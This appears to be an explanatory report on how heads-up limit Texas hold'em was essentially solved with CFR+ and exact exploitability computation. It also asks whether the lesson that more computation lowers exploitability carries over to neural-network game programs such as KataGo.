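# What the solution of heads-up limit hold'em shows about whether exploitability shrinks with compute

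## The game, the measure and the inference

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker for two players ("heads-up") in which the rules fix the size of every bet ("limit") and cap the number of raises. This report calls the two-player version "limit hold'em". In January 2015, three researchers at the University of Alberta and a fourth co-author, Oskari Tammelin, announced in *Science* that they had "essentially weakly solved" it. Their program, Cepheus, plays a strategy so close to perfect that a person could play against it for a lifetime and have no statistical grounds for calling it imperfect. Before then, researchers had solved checkers and Connect Four, where both players see everything, but nobody had solved a nontrivial game that people play competitively and in which the players hide information from each other. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues,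 2017) gives an extended account.

The result bears on whether game-playing programs become harder to exploit simply because their makers spend more computation on them. Most of today's strong programs use neural networks and play games far too large for the Alberta method, so the answer depends on what happened in limit hold'em and how much of it carries over to them.

### The rules

Both players make forced bets before any cards are dealt. The dealer posts the small blind, and the other player posts the big blind, which is twice as large and serves as the unit of stakes. Each player receives two private cards from an ordinary 52-card deck, and a round of betting follows. Three community cards are then dealt face up for both players to use, and a second round of betting follows. There is a third round after the fourth community card and a final round after the fifth. On each turn, a player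 can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If neither player folds, the better five-card hand wins. The players swap seats after every hand.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes a version in which a raise is $100 in the first two rounds and $200 in the last two. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) gives a cap of one bet and three raises per round. Because bet sizes are fixed, a player decides whether to bet but not how much.

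A player who must act knows their own cards, the community cards and the betting so far. An *information set* is the group of all game states that match on these and differ only in the opponent's cards. The player cannot tell these states apart and must use the same strategy in all of them, so the set counts as one decision point. Bowling and colleagues count 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> states in limit hold'em and 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, a ratio of about 990. In the last round, a player can see seven of the 52 cards, and the 45 unseen cards can make 990 two-card hands. The ratio is therefore what one would expect if nearly all the decision points lie in that round.

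A *strategy* assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set. The probabilities matter because a player who always raised with good cards and never with bad ones would reveal to the opponent which kind they held.

### Exploitability

Limit hold'em is a *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A *best response* to a fixed strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it. The player using the best response knows every probability in the opponent's strategy, but sees neither the opponent's cards nor the outcome of any random choice in advance.

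A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average winnings are the same in every equilibrium. This amount is called the *value* of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy wins at least that much on average against any opponent. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that computing an equilibrium takes polynomial time in such games. But the problem is PPAD-hard when there are more players or their interests are not strictly opposed, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm.

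*Exploitability* is the amount by which a strategy falls short of the value of the game, on average, when it meets its best response. Since a poker player sits in both seats in turn, the usual figure averages over the two. Write $\sigma_1$ for the strategy in the dealer's seat and $\sigma_2$ for the strategy in the other seat, $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the average winnings of the two seats, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for the opponent's possible strategies, and $v$ for the value of the game to the dealer. Then

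$$\text{expl}(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(v-\min_{\tau_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\tau_2)\big)+\big(-v-\min_{\tau_1}u_2(\tau_1,\sigma_2)\big)\Big].$$

Because $u_1=-u_2$, the two values cancel and the expression becomes

$$\text{expl}(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\tau_2}u_2(\sigma_1,\tau_2)+\max_{\tau_1}u_1(\tau_1,\sigma_2)\Big].$$

The second form is the practical one because a researcher can calculate it from one best response for each seat, without knowing the value of the game. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy is an equilibrium strategy in both seats.

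Poker wins and losses are measured in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses half a big blind as dealer and a whole one in the other seat, an average of 750 mbb/g. According to Bowling and colleagues, a professional hopes to win about 50 mbb/g from a weaker player.

Published exploitability figures follow different conventions, and may differ by a factor of two for that reason alone. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages over the players, as above. OpenSpiel, a widely used software library of games for research, reports the sum over both players under the name NashConv. *StratFormer* (2026) halves that sum to get a per-player number.

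Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work by hand. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Now take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this mix:

- rock wins ¼ of games and loses ¼, for an average of 0;
- paper wins ½ and loses ¼, for an average of +¼;
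- scissors wins ¼ and loses ½, for an average of −¼.

The best response is to play paper every time, and the exploitability of the biased mix is ¼ per game. (The two seats are identical here, so averaging over them changes nothing.)

### Why a match record is a poor substitute

The same biased player breaks even in the long run against an equilibrium player, because every move averages 0 against an even mix. Against someone who plays scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter each, the biased player wins an average of 1/16 per game. Many games against such opponents would produce a clear winning record, but the player's exploitability would still be ¼, because it depends only on the strategy and the rules, not on the opponents faced.

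Being able to exploit one opponent is also no sign of general strength. The player who beats the biased mix by always choosing paper would lose every game to someone who always chose scissors.

Poker programs show the same gap between match results and exploitability. The Alberta group played its older programs against Cepheus and also computed their exploitability exactly. Polaris, from 2008, lost 22.2 mbb/g to Cepheus, and Hyperborean, from 2009, lost 18.9, so the newer program did about as well or slightly better. But Hyperborean's exploitability was 441 mbb/g, compared with 235 for Polaris. Match losses are also hard to measure. Bowling and colleagues estimate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands leaves a confidence interval of 31 mbb/g, which is wider than the differences in question. They take the comparison between the programs as a warning against judging a strategy by competition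 results alone. The gap probably arises because Cepheus plays its near-equilibrium strategy without looking for a particular opponent's weaknesses, whereas a best response exploits them.

### Tables and function approximators

One way a program can store a strategy is with a *tabular method*, which keeps separate numbers for every information set. *StratFormer*, for example, uses an equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, stored as a table with one row of action probabilities for each of the game's 936 information sets. The program can correct one row without changing the other 935. A table with enough rows can hold any strategy, including an exact equilibrium, but the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of information sets.

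*Function approximation* replaces the table's rows with a formula. A neural network takes in a description of the situation, such as the cards and the betting in poker or the stones on a Go board, and computes action probabilities using the same parameters for every situation. A large game has far more situations than the network has parameters, so the network has to generalise, and it produces probabilities even for situations that never came up in training. This makes networks usable in games too large for a table. But because the parameters are shared, adjusting the probabilities at one decision point also changes them at others.

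A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a single number, the probability of betting, has to serve two decision points. The right probability is 0.9 at point A and 0.1 at point B, and 99% of the training data come from A. The number with the smallest average squared error is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, which is off by 0.008 at A and by 0.792 at B. The average absolute error over the training data is below 0.016, but an opponent who can steer the game to B encounters an error of 0.792 every time. The example overstates the problem, because real networks have millions of parameters and could in principle learn different probabilities for A and B. A table stores a separate probability for each point, so it would avoid the problem if training visited B often enough.

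Generalising from one decision point to its neighbours can evidently save work as well as introduce error. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) tested an algorithm that improves a strategy directly against its worst-case opponent, both in tabular form and with function approximation. The tabular form converged about as fast as established methods in four benchmark games, and the form with function approximation did better than the tabular form in two of them.

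### The inference

With these terms in place, the argument from limit hold'em to other games runs as follows.

1. In limit hold'em, measured exploitability fell as computation rose, down to 0.986 mbb/g.
2. The fall came from computation and general algorithms, and owed little to human knowledge of poker.
3. Programs that learn with neural networks in larger games also get better with more computation.
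4. Therefore their exploitability should fall towards zero as computation grows.

Bowling and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They do assert something close to the second premise, that the breakthroughs behind their result are "general algorithmic advances" that make game-theoretic reasoning more tractable in large models of any sort. It is hard to find anyone who defends the whole argument in print. The nearest statements come from people who report the idea in order to test it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) says that "some have assumed" that the vulnerabilities of AI systems will go away once the systems are capable enough, but doesn't name anyone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the hope that self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself, would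 naturally lead to robustness, and rejects it based on the paper's own attacks on Go programs. So it is fairest to treat the inference as one that a reader of the 2015 result might reasonably make, and to state it as strongly as possible.

There are several reasons to expect exploitability to shrink with more training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. They also point out that self-play should already have taught the program to avoid exploits that are easy to find. If so, more training should leave only weaknesses that are harder and harder to discover. And they cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that real games become more *transitive* as skill rises, meaning that among strong players, if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. Cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors would then be mostly a problem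 for beginners.

Go seems an especially favourable case. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives three reasons: the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game there is no basic conflict between playing well on average and playing well against a worst-case opponent. The third premise also holds up well in Go, at least for playing strength. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it, beat two earlier leading programs after 513 GPU-days of training, and its later networks, trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, are stronger still. Computation during play helps too. Without search, KataGo's network is competitive with top professionals, and with 4,096 steps of search per move the program is much stronger than the best humans.

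Optimists can also point out that experts have been too pessimistic before. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who had worked on methods for solving games, judged that the field was "nowhere close" to solving full-scale poker and would probably never get there. The Alberta solution appeared less than two decades later. Anyone who says today that some larger game is out of reach should take that precedent into account.

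The inference is also more plausible if it claims only that exploitability keeps falling as computation grows, until the remaining weaknesses are too small or too well hidden to matter. Nobody expects a Go program to reach an exploitability of exactly zero, since perfect play in Go is computationally out of reach, and even Cepheus did not reach zero in heads-up limit hold'em.

Even so, the argument is missing a step. The first premise is about a fall in exploitability, but the third is about a rise in playing strength, which programmers judge by matches. The rock-paper-scissors player and the two Alberta programs show that one can improve without the other. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the computation that makes a learned program stronger makes it less exploitable too, and limit hold'em alone cannot establish that. Whether it is true seems to depend on how the program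 represents its strategy, which decision points its training covers, how researchers measure exploitability, and how large and regular the game is.

Cepheus was computed with CFR+, a tabular method that stores separate numbers for every information set. Such a table can represent an equilibrium, so further computation could keep correcting every entry. With a neural network, the best reachable strategy depends on what the network can express and what training finds. More computation may loosen both limits by allowing larger networks and longer training, but it isn't guaranteed to remove them.

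Coverage is separate from representation, although in practice the two tend to change together. Every pass of CFR+ covered the entire game tree, including lines of play that no sensible player would enter. Programs such as KataGo learn from games against themselves, which contain mainly the positions that the current version tends to reach. An opponent looking for weaknesses has good reason to steer the game toward other positions. A hundred times more self-play might therefore greatly improve play in familiar positions but barely change it in the others.

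The Alberta group could compute the best response to its strategy and so knew the exploitability exactly. Wang and colleagues consider that infeasible in Go, which has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states. Researchers can instead train an opponent against one fixed program and measure its winnings, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the trained opponent wins 0.1 per game more than the value of the game, exploitability is at least 0.1. If it wins no more than that value, either the program has no weakness or the training failed to find one. So if trained opponents win less and less against successive versions of a program, exploitability may be falling, or the remaining weaknesses may only be getting harder to find.

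The size and regularity of a game affect everything else. Limit hold'em is the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively, and it is very regular. Its four suits are interchangeable, so the Alberta group could merge information sets that differ only in the names of the suits. This cut the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup>, a factor of about 23, close to the 24 possible ways of relabelling four suits. The exact best-response calculation also relied on regularities in the payoffs. No-limit hold'em has the same cards and betting rounds, but a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, so there are vastly more possible betting sequences. When a game is too large to store in a table, programs that play it need some kind of approximation, training can visit only a sample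 of the decision points, and an exact best response usually can't be computed either. Greater size alone can therefore make all the conditions that held in limit hold'em fail together.

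## How limit hold'em was solved and how the solution was checked

A program produced Cepheus by playing limit hold'em against itself for 68.5 days. It used CFR+, a faster variant of *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Both methods track how well each action has done at every decision point and adjust the strategy at each point separately.

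### Regret at one decision

Suppose a player faces the same choice again and again. In round $t$ the player takes action $a$ with probability $\sigma^t(a)$, and afterwards learns $v^t(a)$, the amount that each action would have earned. The *regret* for an action after $T$ rounds is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action every time:

$$R^T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta R^t(a),\qquad \Delta R^t(a)=v^t(a)-\sum_b\sigma^t(b)\,v^t(b).$$

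*Regret matching*, a rule that goes back to work by David Blackwell in 1956, turns these regrets into probabilities for the next round. The player drops every action with negative regret and chooses among the rest in proportion to their regrets:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R^T(a),0)}{\sum_b\max(R^T(b),0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each one with equal probability. Under this rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero no matter how the values change.

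In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret means low exploitability. When both players follow the rule, each player's average regret is the amount a best response to the opponent's average strategy would have won, minus the amount the player actually won. The actual winnings cancel in the sum of the two average regrets, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The sum is therefore the total that the two best responses would win, which is twice the exploitability of the pair of average strategies.

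### One table entry for each action

Poker has too many complete strategies for anyone to apply regret matching to them directly. A deterministic strategy picks one action at every information set. Even the toy game Leduc hold'em, which has 288 information sets once equivalent cards count as one, has more than 10<sup>86</sup> such strategies, according to Bowling and colleagues. CFR instead runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. The regrets at the information sets add up to an upper limit on the regret of the whole strategy, so it is enough to drive each of them down.

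Each copy needs a value for each of its actions. CFR uses the *counterfactual value*, which is the player's expected winnings after the action, weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play lead to that point. The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there. Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, a doctoral thesis by one of the four people who solved the game, breaks each iteration into four steps:

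1. Compute the current strategy at every information set from the stored regrets.
2. Add the current strategy to a running average.
3. Compute the counterfactual value of every action, given both players' current strategies.
4. Add to each action's regret the difference between its value and the value of the current mixture of actions.

Leaving out the player's own choices lets the computation find weaknesses that a player could exploit in lines of play that seldom or never occur. Suppose that player A would respond badly to an odd raise that player B currently never makes. The computation still works out what B would win by making it, so B's regret for not raising goes up and B starts to make the raise. A's regrets at the decision points after the raise then begin to change as well.

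CFR stores two numbers for each action, a regret and an entry in the average strategy, so its memory grows in proportion to the number of information sets. Earlier efficient linear-programming methods needed memory that grew with the square of that number. By 2012 researchers had used CFR on simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 3.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> information sets. The full game has 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup>, about 360 times as many, even after merging those that differ only by suit.

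### What CFR+ changes

Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, list four differences between CFR+ and the original method. The most important is a new rule for updating regrets, called *regret-matching+*. In place of the true regret, CFR+ stores a number $Q$ that never falls below zero:

$$Q^t(a)=\max\big(Q^{t-1}(a)+\Delta R^t(a),\,0\big).$$

The probability of each action is then its share of the total $Q$ at that information set.

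In an example information set, a player can fold, call or raise. Folding has done badly over many iterations, so its regret under ordinary CFR is −300, while the regret is 10 for calling and 30 for raising. Under CFR+, the value for folding is 0 and the other two values are the same as under CFR. Both methods therefore fold with probability 0, call with probability 0.25 and raise with probability 0.75. The opponent's strategy then changes, so that folding is worth −10, calling −18 and raising −30. The current mixture is worth 0.25 × (−18) + 0.75 × (−30) = −27, so each action's regret changes by its value plus 27.

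| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New value | −10 | −18 | −30 |
| Change in regret | +17 | +9 | −3 |
| CFR, stored number | −300 → −283 | 10 → 19 | 30 → 27 |
| CFR, next probability | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| CFR+, stored number | 0 → 17 | 10 → 19 | 30 → 27 |
| CFR+, next probability | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Folding is now the best action, and CFR+ immediately gives it a probability of 27%. Under CFR, its regret is still far below zero and would take 35 updates to turn positive if every iteration produced the same values.

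Burch gives a starker example with two actions. For $N$ rounds the left action pays 1 and the right action pays −1, and for the next $N$ rounds the payoffs are reversed. A player who uses regret matching chooses evenly in the first round and then goes left every time, finishing with a total of −1. A player who switched halfway would have earned $2N$. Regret-matching+ is guaranteed not to fall this far behind a player who switches once. In self-play the opponent's strategy keeps changing, so the best action at a decision point often changes too, which is probably part of why CFR+ is faster. Tammelin and colleagues describe their explanation as partial.

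CFR+ also updates every information set in every iteration. Many implementations of CFR instead sample a small part of the game tree each time, so an iteration takes much less computation but gives noisier results.

CFR+ also updates the players in turn. It revises one player's regrets, computes that player's new strategy, and only then revises the other player's regrets against it. The original CFR revised both at once. Burch's tests in Leduc hold'em suggest that the speed of CFR+ depends on updating in turn. He fitted straight lines to exploitability against iterations on logarithmic scales. In these fits, ten times as many iterations reduced the exploitability of the average strategy by a factor of about 33 with alternating updates and about 4 with simultaneous updates.

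The same tests help explain why sampling and CFR+ combine badly. If each iteration touches only a small part of the tree, one player's changes seldom affect the decision points that the other player updates next, so the updates are effectively simultaneous. Burch reports that his group tried and failed to build a sampled version of CFR+ that would beat sampled CFR. The fast convergence in limit hold'em therefore came from a procedure that has to visit the whole game in every iteration.

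The last difference is in how the two algorithms average their strategies. CFR weights all iterations equally, whereas CFR+ gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$, so that later, better strategies count for more. The convergence proof covers this average, but Cepheus plays the *current* strategy, which is determined by the final regrets. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average but, as they explain in a footnote, discarded it because it measured as more exploitable.

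No theorem guaranteed that the current strategy's exploitability would fall so quickly, and in smaller games it fell more slowly. By Burch's fits, ten times as many iterations reduced it by a factor of about 2 in Leduc hold'em, about 6 in Rhode Island hold'em (a simplified poker game with one private card per player), and about 30 in limit hold'em. Burch expects the current strategy to be far slower than the average strategy when used as a general shortcut. The claim to have solved limit hold'em therefore depends on a measurement of the finished strategy, and the theory behind CFR+ could not have established it alone.

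### Fitting the table onto disks

Limit hold'em has about 2.6 actions per information set, or roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> actions in all. Tables storing two four-byte numbers for each action would take up 262 tebibytes (TiB; one is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The Alberta group had a cluster of 200 computers with a one-terabyte disk each, so the tables would not have fitted on all the disks together, let alone in memory.

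The group compressed the numbers in three stages. In the first, *fixed-point rounding*, the program multiplies each number by a scaling factor and drops the digits after the decimal point. With a scaling factor of 4, a regret of 3.37 becomes 13.48 and then 13, which converts back to 3.25. The program calculates with ordinary floating-point numbers and rounds only when it stores the results. Whole numbers with fewer digits contain less information and compress better.

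In the second stage, the program sorts the data so that similar numbers are next to each other in the file. For a given betting sequence and set of community cards, hands of similar strength tend to have similar regrets. The program sorts the sets of community cards by how many suits could still make a flush in each round, and then by the ranks of the cards. Within each set, it sorts the private hands by how often they would win across all possible opposing hands and future cards.

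In the third stage, the program predicts each number in the sorted file from earlier ones and stores only the prediction error. If it predicted that each number would equal the last, the sequence 410, 413, 415, 414 would become 410 followed by +3, +2 and −1. A compression program can pack small errors into less space than large numbers. To read the file, the program makes the same predictions and adds the errors back.

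Only the rounding loses information. Sorting and prediction use the similarity between neighbouring hands, but they don't force the hands to have similar strategies. If one hand needs a very different number from its neighbour, the stored error is larger and takes up more space, but the rounded number is still recovered exactly. Every information set kept its own entry for every action throughout the run. The only merging was by suit, which loses nothing. A neural network also saves space by using similarity, but it doesn't store a separate entry for each information set.

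Bowling and colleagues give compression ratios of about 13 to 1 for the regrets and 28 to 1 for the average strategy. According to Tammelin and colleagues, the compressed regrets took up 10.9 TiB. Uncompressed, they would have needed about 131 TiB, so they shrank by a factor of about 12, including some file system overhead. Dividing 262 TiB by 10.9 TiB would wrongly give a factor of 24, because the larger figure also includes the average strategy.

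### How coarse the rounding could be

Tammelin and colleagues tested the rounding in Rhode Island hold'em, which has about four million information sets after merging by suit. They ran CFR+ with eleven scaling factors between 0.25 and 64. All eleven runs followed the same path for the first 100 iterations. After that, the runs with small factors, which round more coarsely, fell behind one after another, and four of them did not get down to 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations.

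The likely reason is that coarse rounding can erase small changes in regret. With a factor of 0.25, the program can store only multiples of 4. If an action's entry is 0 and its regret goes up by 3, the program multiplies 3 by 0.25, gets 0.75, cuts off the decimals and stores 0. If the regret goes up by 3 in every later iteration, the entry still stays at 0. Early in a run most changes are large and the rounding hardly matters, but near an equilibrium the remaining changes are small and can be lost.

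This test is the closest the limit hold'em work comes to an experiment on approximation. All eleven runs had a complete table, used the same algorithm and visited every decision point, but the four whose numbers were too coarse did not reach the target within the test's 2,000 iterations. Further computation had either stopped helping or was helping too slowly, so some of the four might have reached the target later. Finer rounding fixed the problem but generally needed more storage. Very coarse rounding could also end up taking more space, because a run that converges slowly keeps accumulating regrets, and larger regrets need more digits. For the full game, the group had to tune the rounding factor carefully to reach the target before the disks filled up.

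### The computation

The cluster's 200 computers had 24 processor cores each, or 4,800 in total. The group split the game tree after the second round of betting, when there are 63 possible betting sequences and 1,755 essentially different sets of three community cards. This gives 63 × 1,755 = 110,565 subgames. One computer handled the first two rounds, and the other 199 handled about 556 subgames each.

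In each iteration, the first computer sent the computer handling each subgame the probabilities that the players would reach it with each possible hand. That computer loaded the compressed regrets from its disk, decompressed them a block at a time, updated them, compressed them again and sent back the value of each hand. The messages totaled only about 2 gibibytes per iteration, and using disks instead of memory added about 5% to the running time. CFR+ suits this arrangement because it updates everything in a subgame at once. A method that updated a few random entries at a time would have had to decompress whole blocks to reach them.

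The group ran 1,579 iterations, which took 61 minutes each on average. The computation took 900 core-years in total, meaning that a single core would have needed 900 years. This includes computing the average strategy, which was discarded, so Cepheus alone would have needed somewhat less computation. The University of Alberta has released the CFR+ program as open source.

### Computing exploitability exactly

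The usual way to compute a best response works backwards from the end of the hand. The strategy under test is fixed, so for any sequence of bets one can calculate how likely it was to bet that way with each pair of cards it might hold. At the end of the hand, the calculation uses these probabilities to find the average winnings for each pair of cards the best responder might hold. At each of the best responder's decisions, it takes the action with the highest value. At the tested strategy's decisions and at the deals, it adds up the values of the branches. The value at the start of the hand is what the best response wins.

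The method visits every state of the game once, which was impractical for limit hold'em. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues put the number of states at 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup>, about three times the count Bowling and colleagues give. At three billion states per second, a single calculation would have taken ten years. Johanson's team combined four improvements to cut this to about a day.

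The biggest speedup came from walking through *public states*. A public state consists of the bets and the community cards, but neither player's hand. In each one, the best responder may hold any of up to 1,326 two-card hands. The usual method goes through the tree separately for each hand and looks up the opponent's strategy every time. The opponent can't see the best responder's cards, so the opponent's probabilities are the same for all of these hands. The new method looks them up once and carries a list of hands through the tree together. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

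They also found a quicker way to evaluate the final hands. With five community cards on the table, each player may hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million comparisons. The new method sorts the hands by strength. For the weakest hand, it adds up the probabilities of the opposing hands that beat it, tie with it and lose to it. For each stronger hand, it moves the boundaries between these three groups slightly, so one pass through the list is enough. Because two players can't hold the same card, the method also subtracts the probabilities of opposing hands that contain either of the player's cards, then adds back the probability of the hand that contains both, which was subtracted twice. The result is identical to that of the full comparison, and the evaluation runs 7.7 times faster.

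Suit symmetries reduced the tree by another factor of 21.5. This step is valid only if the strategy under test plays hands the same way when they differ only in the names of the suits. The group then divided the work into 24,570 independent parts, split by the first-round betting, the first three community cards and the best responder's seat. Each part took about 4.5 minutes, so the whole computation would take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72 processors.

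None of the four steps involves sampling or guesswork, so the answer is exact apart from floating-point rounding. Johanson and colleagues checked the program on strategies simple enough for others to analyse. It gave the correct value of 750 mbb/g for a player who always folds. For a player who always raises, it gave 3,697.69 mbb/g, which matches a figure calculated independently by a member of an online poker forum in 2007. Bowling and colleagues say they also verified the method on small games.

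This calculation can't miss a weakness, as a trained opponent might, because it compares all the replies that the rules allow. It requires the strategy's probabilities at every information set in the game, which are easy to get if the strategy is stored as a table. Getting them was impractical for PsOpti4, a 2003 Alberta program that took too long over each decision, so Bowling and colleagues could not give an exploitability figure for it.

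### The curve and the threshold

The group could track its progress by measuring exploitability exactly. One measurement takes about as much work as one iteration of CFR, so occasional checks added little computation. Burch says that the group used these measurements to decide when to stop.

Bowling and colleagues plot exploitability against computation time on two logarithmic axes. The curve falls to 0.986 mbb/g at the end of the 900 core-years. Burch fitted a line to the last 90% of the iterations and found that exploitability fell roughly as $T^{-1.48}$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. Extrapolating back from the end point at this rate implies about 30 mbb/g after a tenth of the run. The worst-case bound for CFR+ guarantees only about a threefold fall between that point and the end. Burch also found a bug that made the published exploitability of the *average* strategy wrong by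 around 10% near the end of the run. He reports no error in the figures for the current strategy, which Cepheus plays.

If the trend continued, another tenfold reduction in exploitability would take nearly five times as many iterations, or somewhat over 4,000 core-years. The trend might not continue that far with the same rounding, given what happened in Rhode Island hold'em. But the measured part of the curve is strong evidence that exploitability can fall as computation increases, because it comes from a single run that changed only the number of iterations and kept the table, the algorithm and the coverage of the game the same.

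The group stopped just below 1 mbb/g because that met their definition of *essentially weakly solved*. In Victor Allis's classification, a game is *weakly solved* when someone has found a strategy for each player that secures at least the value of the game from the starting position. A method that only approaches an equilibrium never fully meets this standard, so Bowling and colleagues added the word *essentially*. They made the lifetime test precise by requiring that a lifetime of play not show, with 95% confidence, that the strategy is imperfect.

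They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands. The player uses the best response throughout and never makes a mistake. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over the lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,320,000, or about 0.00064 big blinds. In a normal distribution, one result in twenty lies at least 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold is therefore

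$$\frac{1.64\times 5}{\sqrt{200\times 12\times 365\times 70}}\approx 0.00105\ \text{big blinds per hand},$$

or 1.05 mbb/g, which the group rounded down to 1.

At 0.986 mbb/g, the imaginary player would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus over a lifetime. Luck gives that total a standard deviation of about 39,000 big blinds, so Cepheus would still have about a 6% chance of finishing ahead. The threshold depends on the human lifespan in the definition. A program that played a hundred times as many hands could detect an exploitability of about 0.1 mbb/g, so Cepheus would not count as perfect by that standard.

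Real opponents did much worse. After publication in 2015, the group let visitors to its website play against Cepheus and inspect its strategy. Over two years, visitors played about 3.56 million hands and lost 170 mbb/g on average. To avoid mistaking lucky players for strong ones, Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 players with at least 500 hands by their results in half of their games, then checked their results in the other half. The top-ranked fifth still lost 87 mbb/g in those remaining games.

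The best-response calculations also put narrow bounds on the value of the game. Cepheus's strategy for the dealer's seat wins at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent, so the value to the dealer can't be lower than that. Its strategy for the other seat loses at most 89.7 mbb/g to any dealer, so the value can't be higher than that. The gap of about 2 mbb/g is, by definition, twice the exploitability. The lower bound is positive, which proves that the dealer has the advantage in limit hold'em, as poker players had long believed.

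## Coarser strategies for the same game, measured exactly

Before Cepheus, nobody had enough storage to solve all of limit hold'em with a table. So poker researchers solved an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats groups of similar information sets as one, and used its solution to play the full game. These older programs could only approximate an equilibrium, as programs with neural networks do in larger games, but the Alberta group could still compute their exploitability in the full game exactly. These measurements give direct evidence of how more computation affects a strategy that is too coarse to be an equilibrium.

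### One entry for many decision points

A card abstraction sorts hands into groups called *buckets*. A typical method ranks hands by their chance of winning once the remaining cards are dealt, then divides the ranking into equal parts. For any betting sequence, all the hands in a bucket share the same action probabilities. During play, the program finds its hand's bucket and uses those probabilities.

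An abstraction is a simple function approximator because its stored parameters determine play at a much larger number of decision points. Changing one bucket's row changes the play of every hand in that bucket. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) explains that merged hands must be played identically, so a poor grouping raises exploitability. Unlike a neural network, an abstraction has groups that its designers fix before solving begins, and adjusting one bucket leaves the others unchanged. Training can also reach every bucket, so researchers can study the effect of a coarse representation without the effect of incomplete coverage.

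Hyperborean 2011, the Alberta group's entry in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition, had 5.8 billion information sets. Each stood for an average of about 2,400 information sets in the full game, counting those that differ only by suit as one. The merging was uneven because the abstraction kept every distinction except suit in the first two rounds and used buckets only in the last two.

Abstractions also differ in whether they keep information from earlier rounds. With *perfect recall*, a program distinguishes two hands in the last round if they were in different buckets earlier. With *imperfect recall*, it can discard the earlier buckets, which leaves room for finer distinctions between current hands. Imperfect recall undermines the theory, because the abstract game may have no Nash equilibrium, but it often produces stronger programs.

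### The record from 2003 to 2014

Bowling and colleagues list the exploitability of the Alberta programs beside their average losses to Cepheus, both in mbb/g. The competition entries were called Hyperborean, and Polaris played in two matches against professionals.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (2003) | not computed | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
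| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

Most matches consisted of a million pairs of hands. In each pair, the programs played the same cards twice and swapped seats, which removes much of the luck. PsOpti4 was so slow that it played only 20,000 pairs.

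Exploitability mostly fell over the years. From Hyperborean 2007 to Hyperborean 2011, it dropped by a factor of 2.8, while the loss to Cepheus dropped by a factor of 3.4. For these two programs, the match results alone would have given roughly the right trend in exploitability. The later programs used more computation and larger abstractions, but they also used better algorithms and better ways of grouping hands, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of computation.

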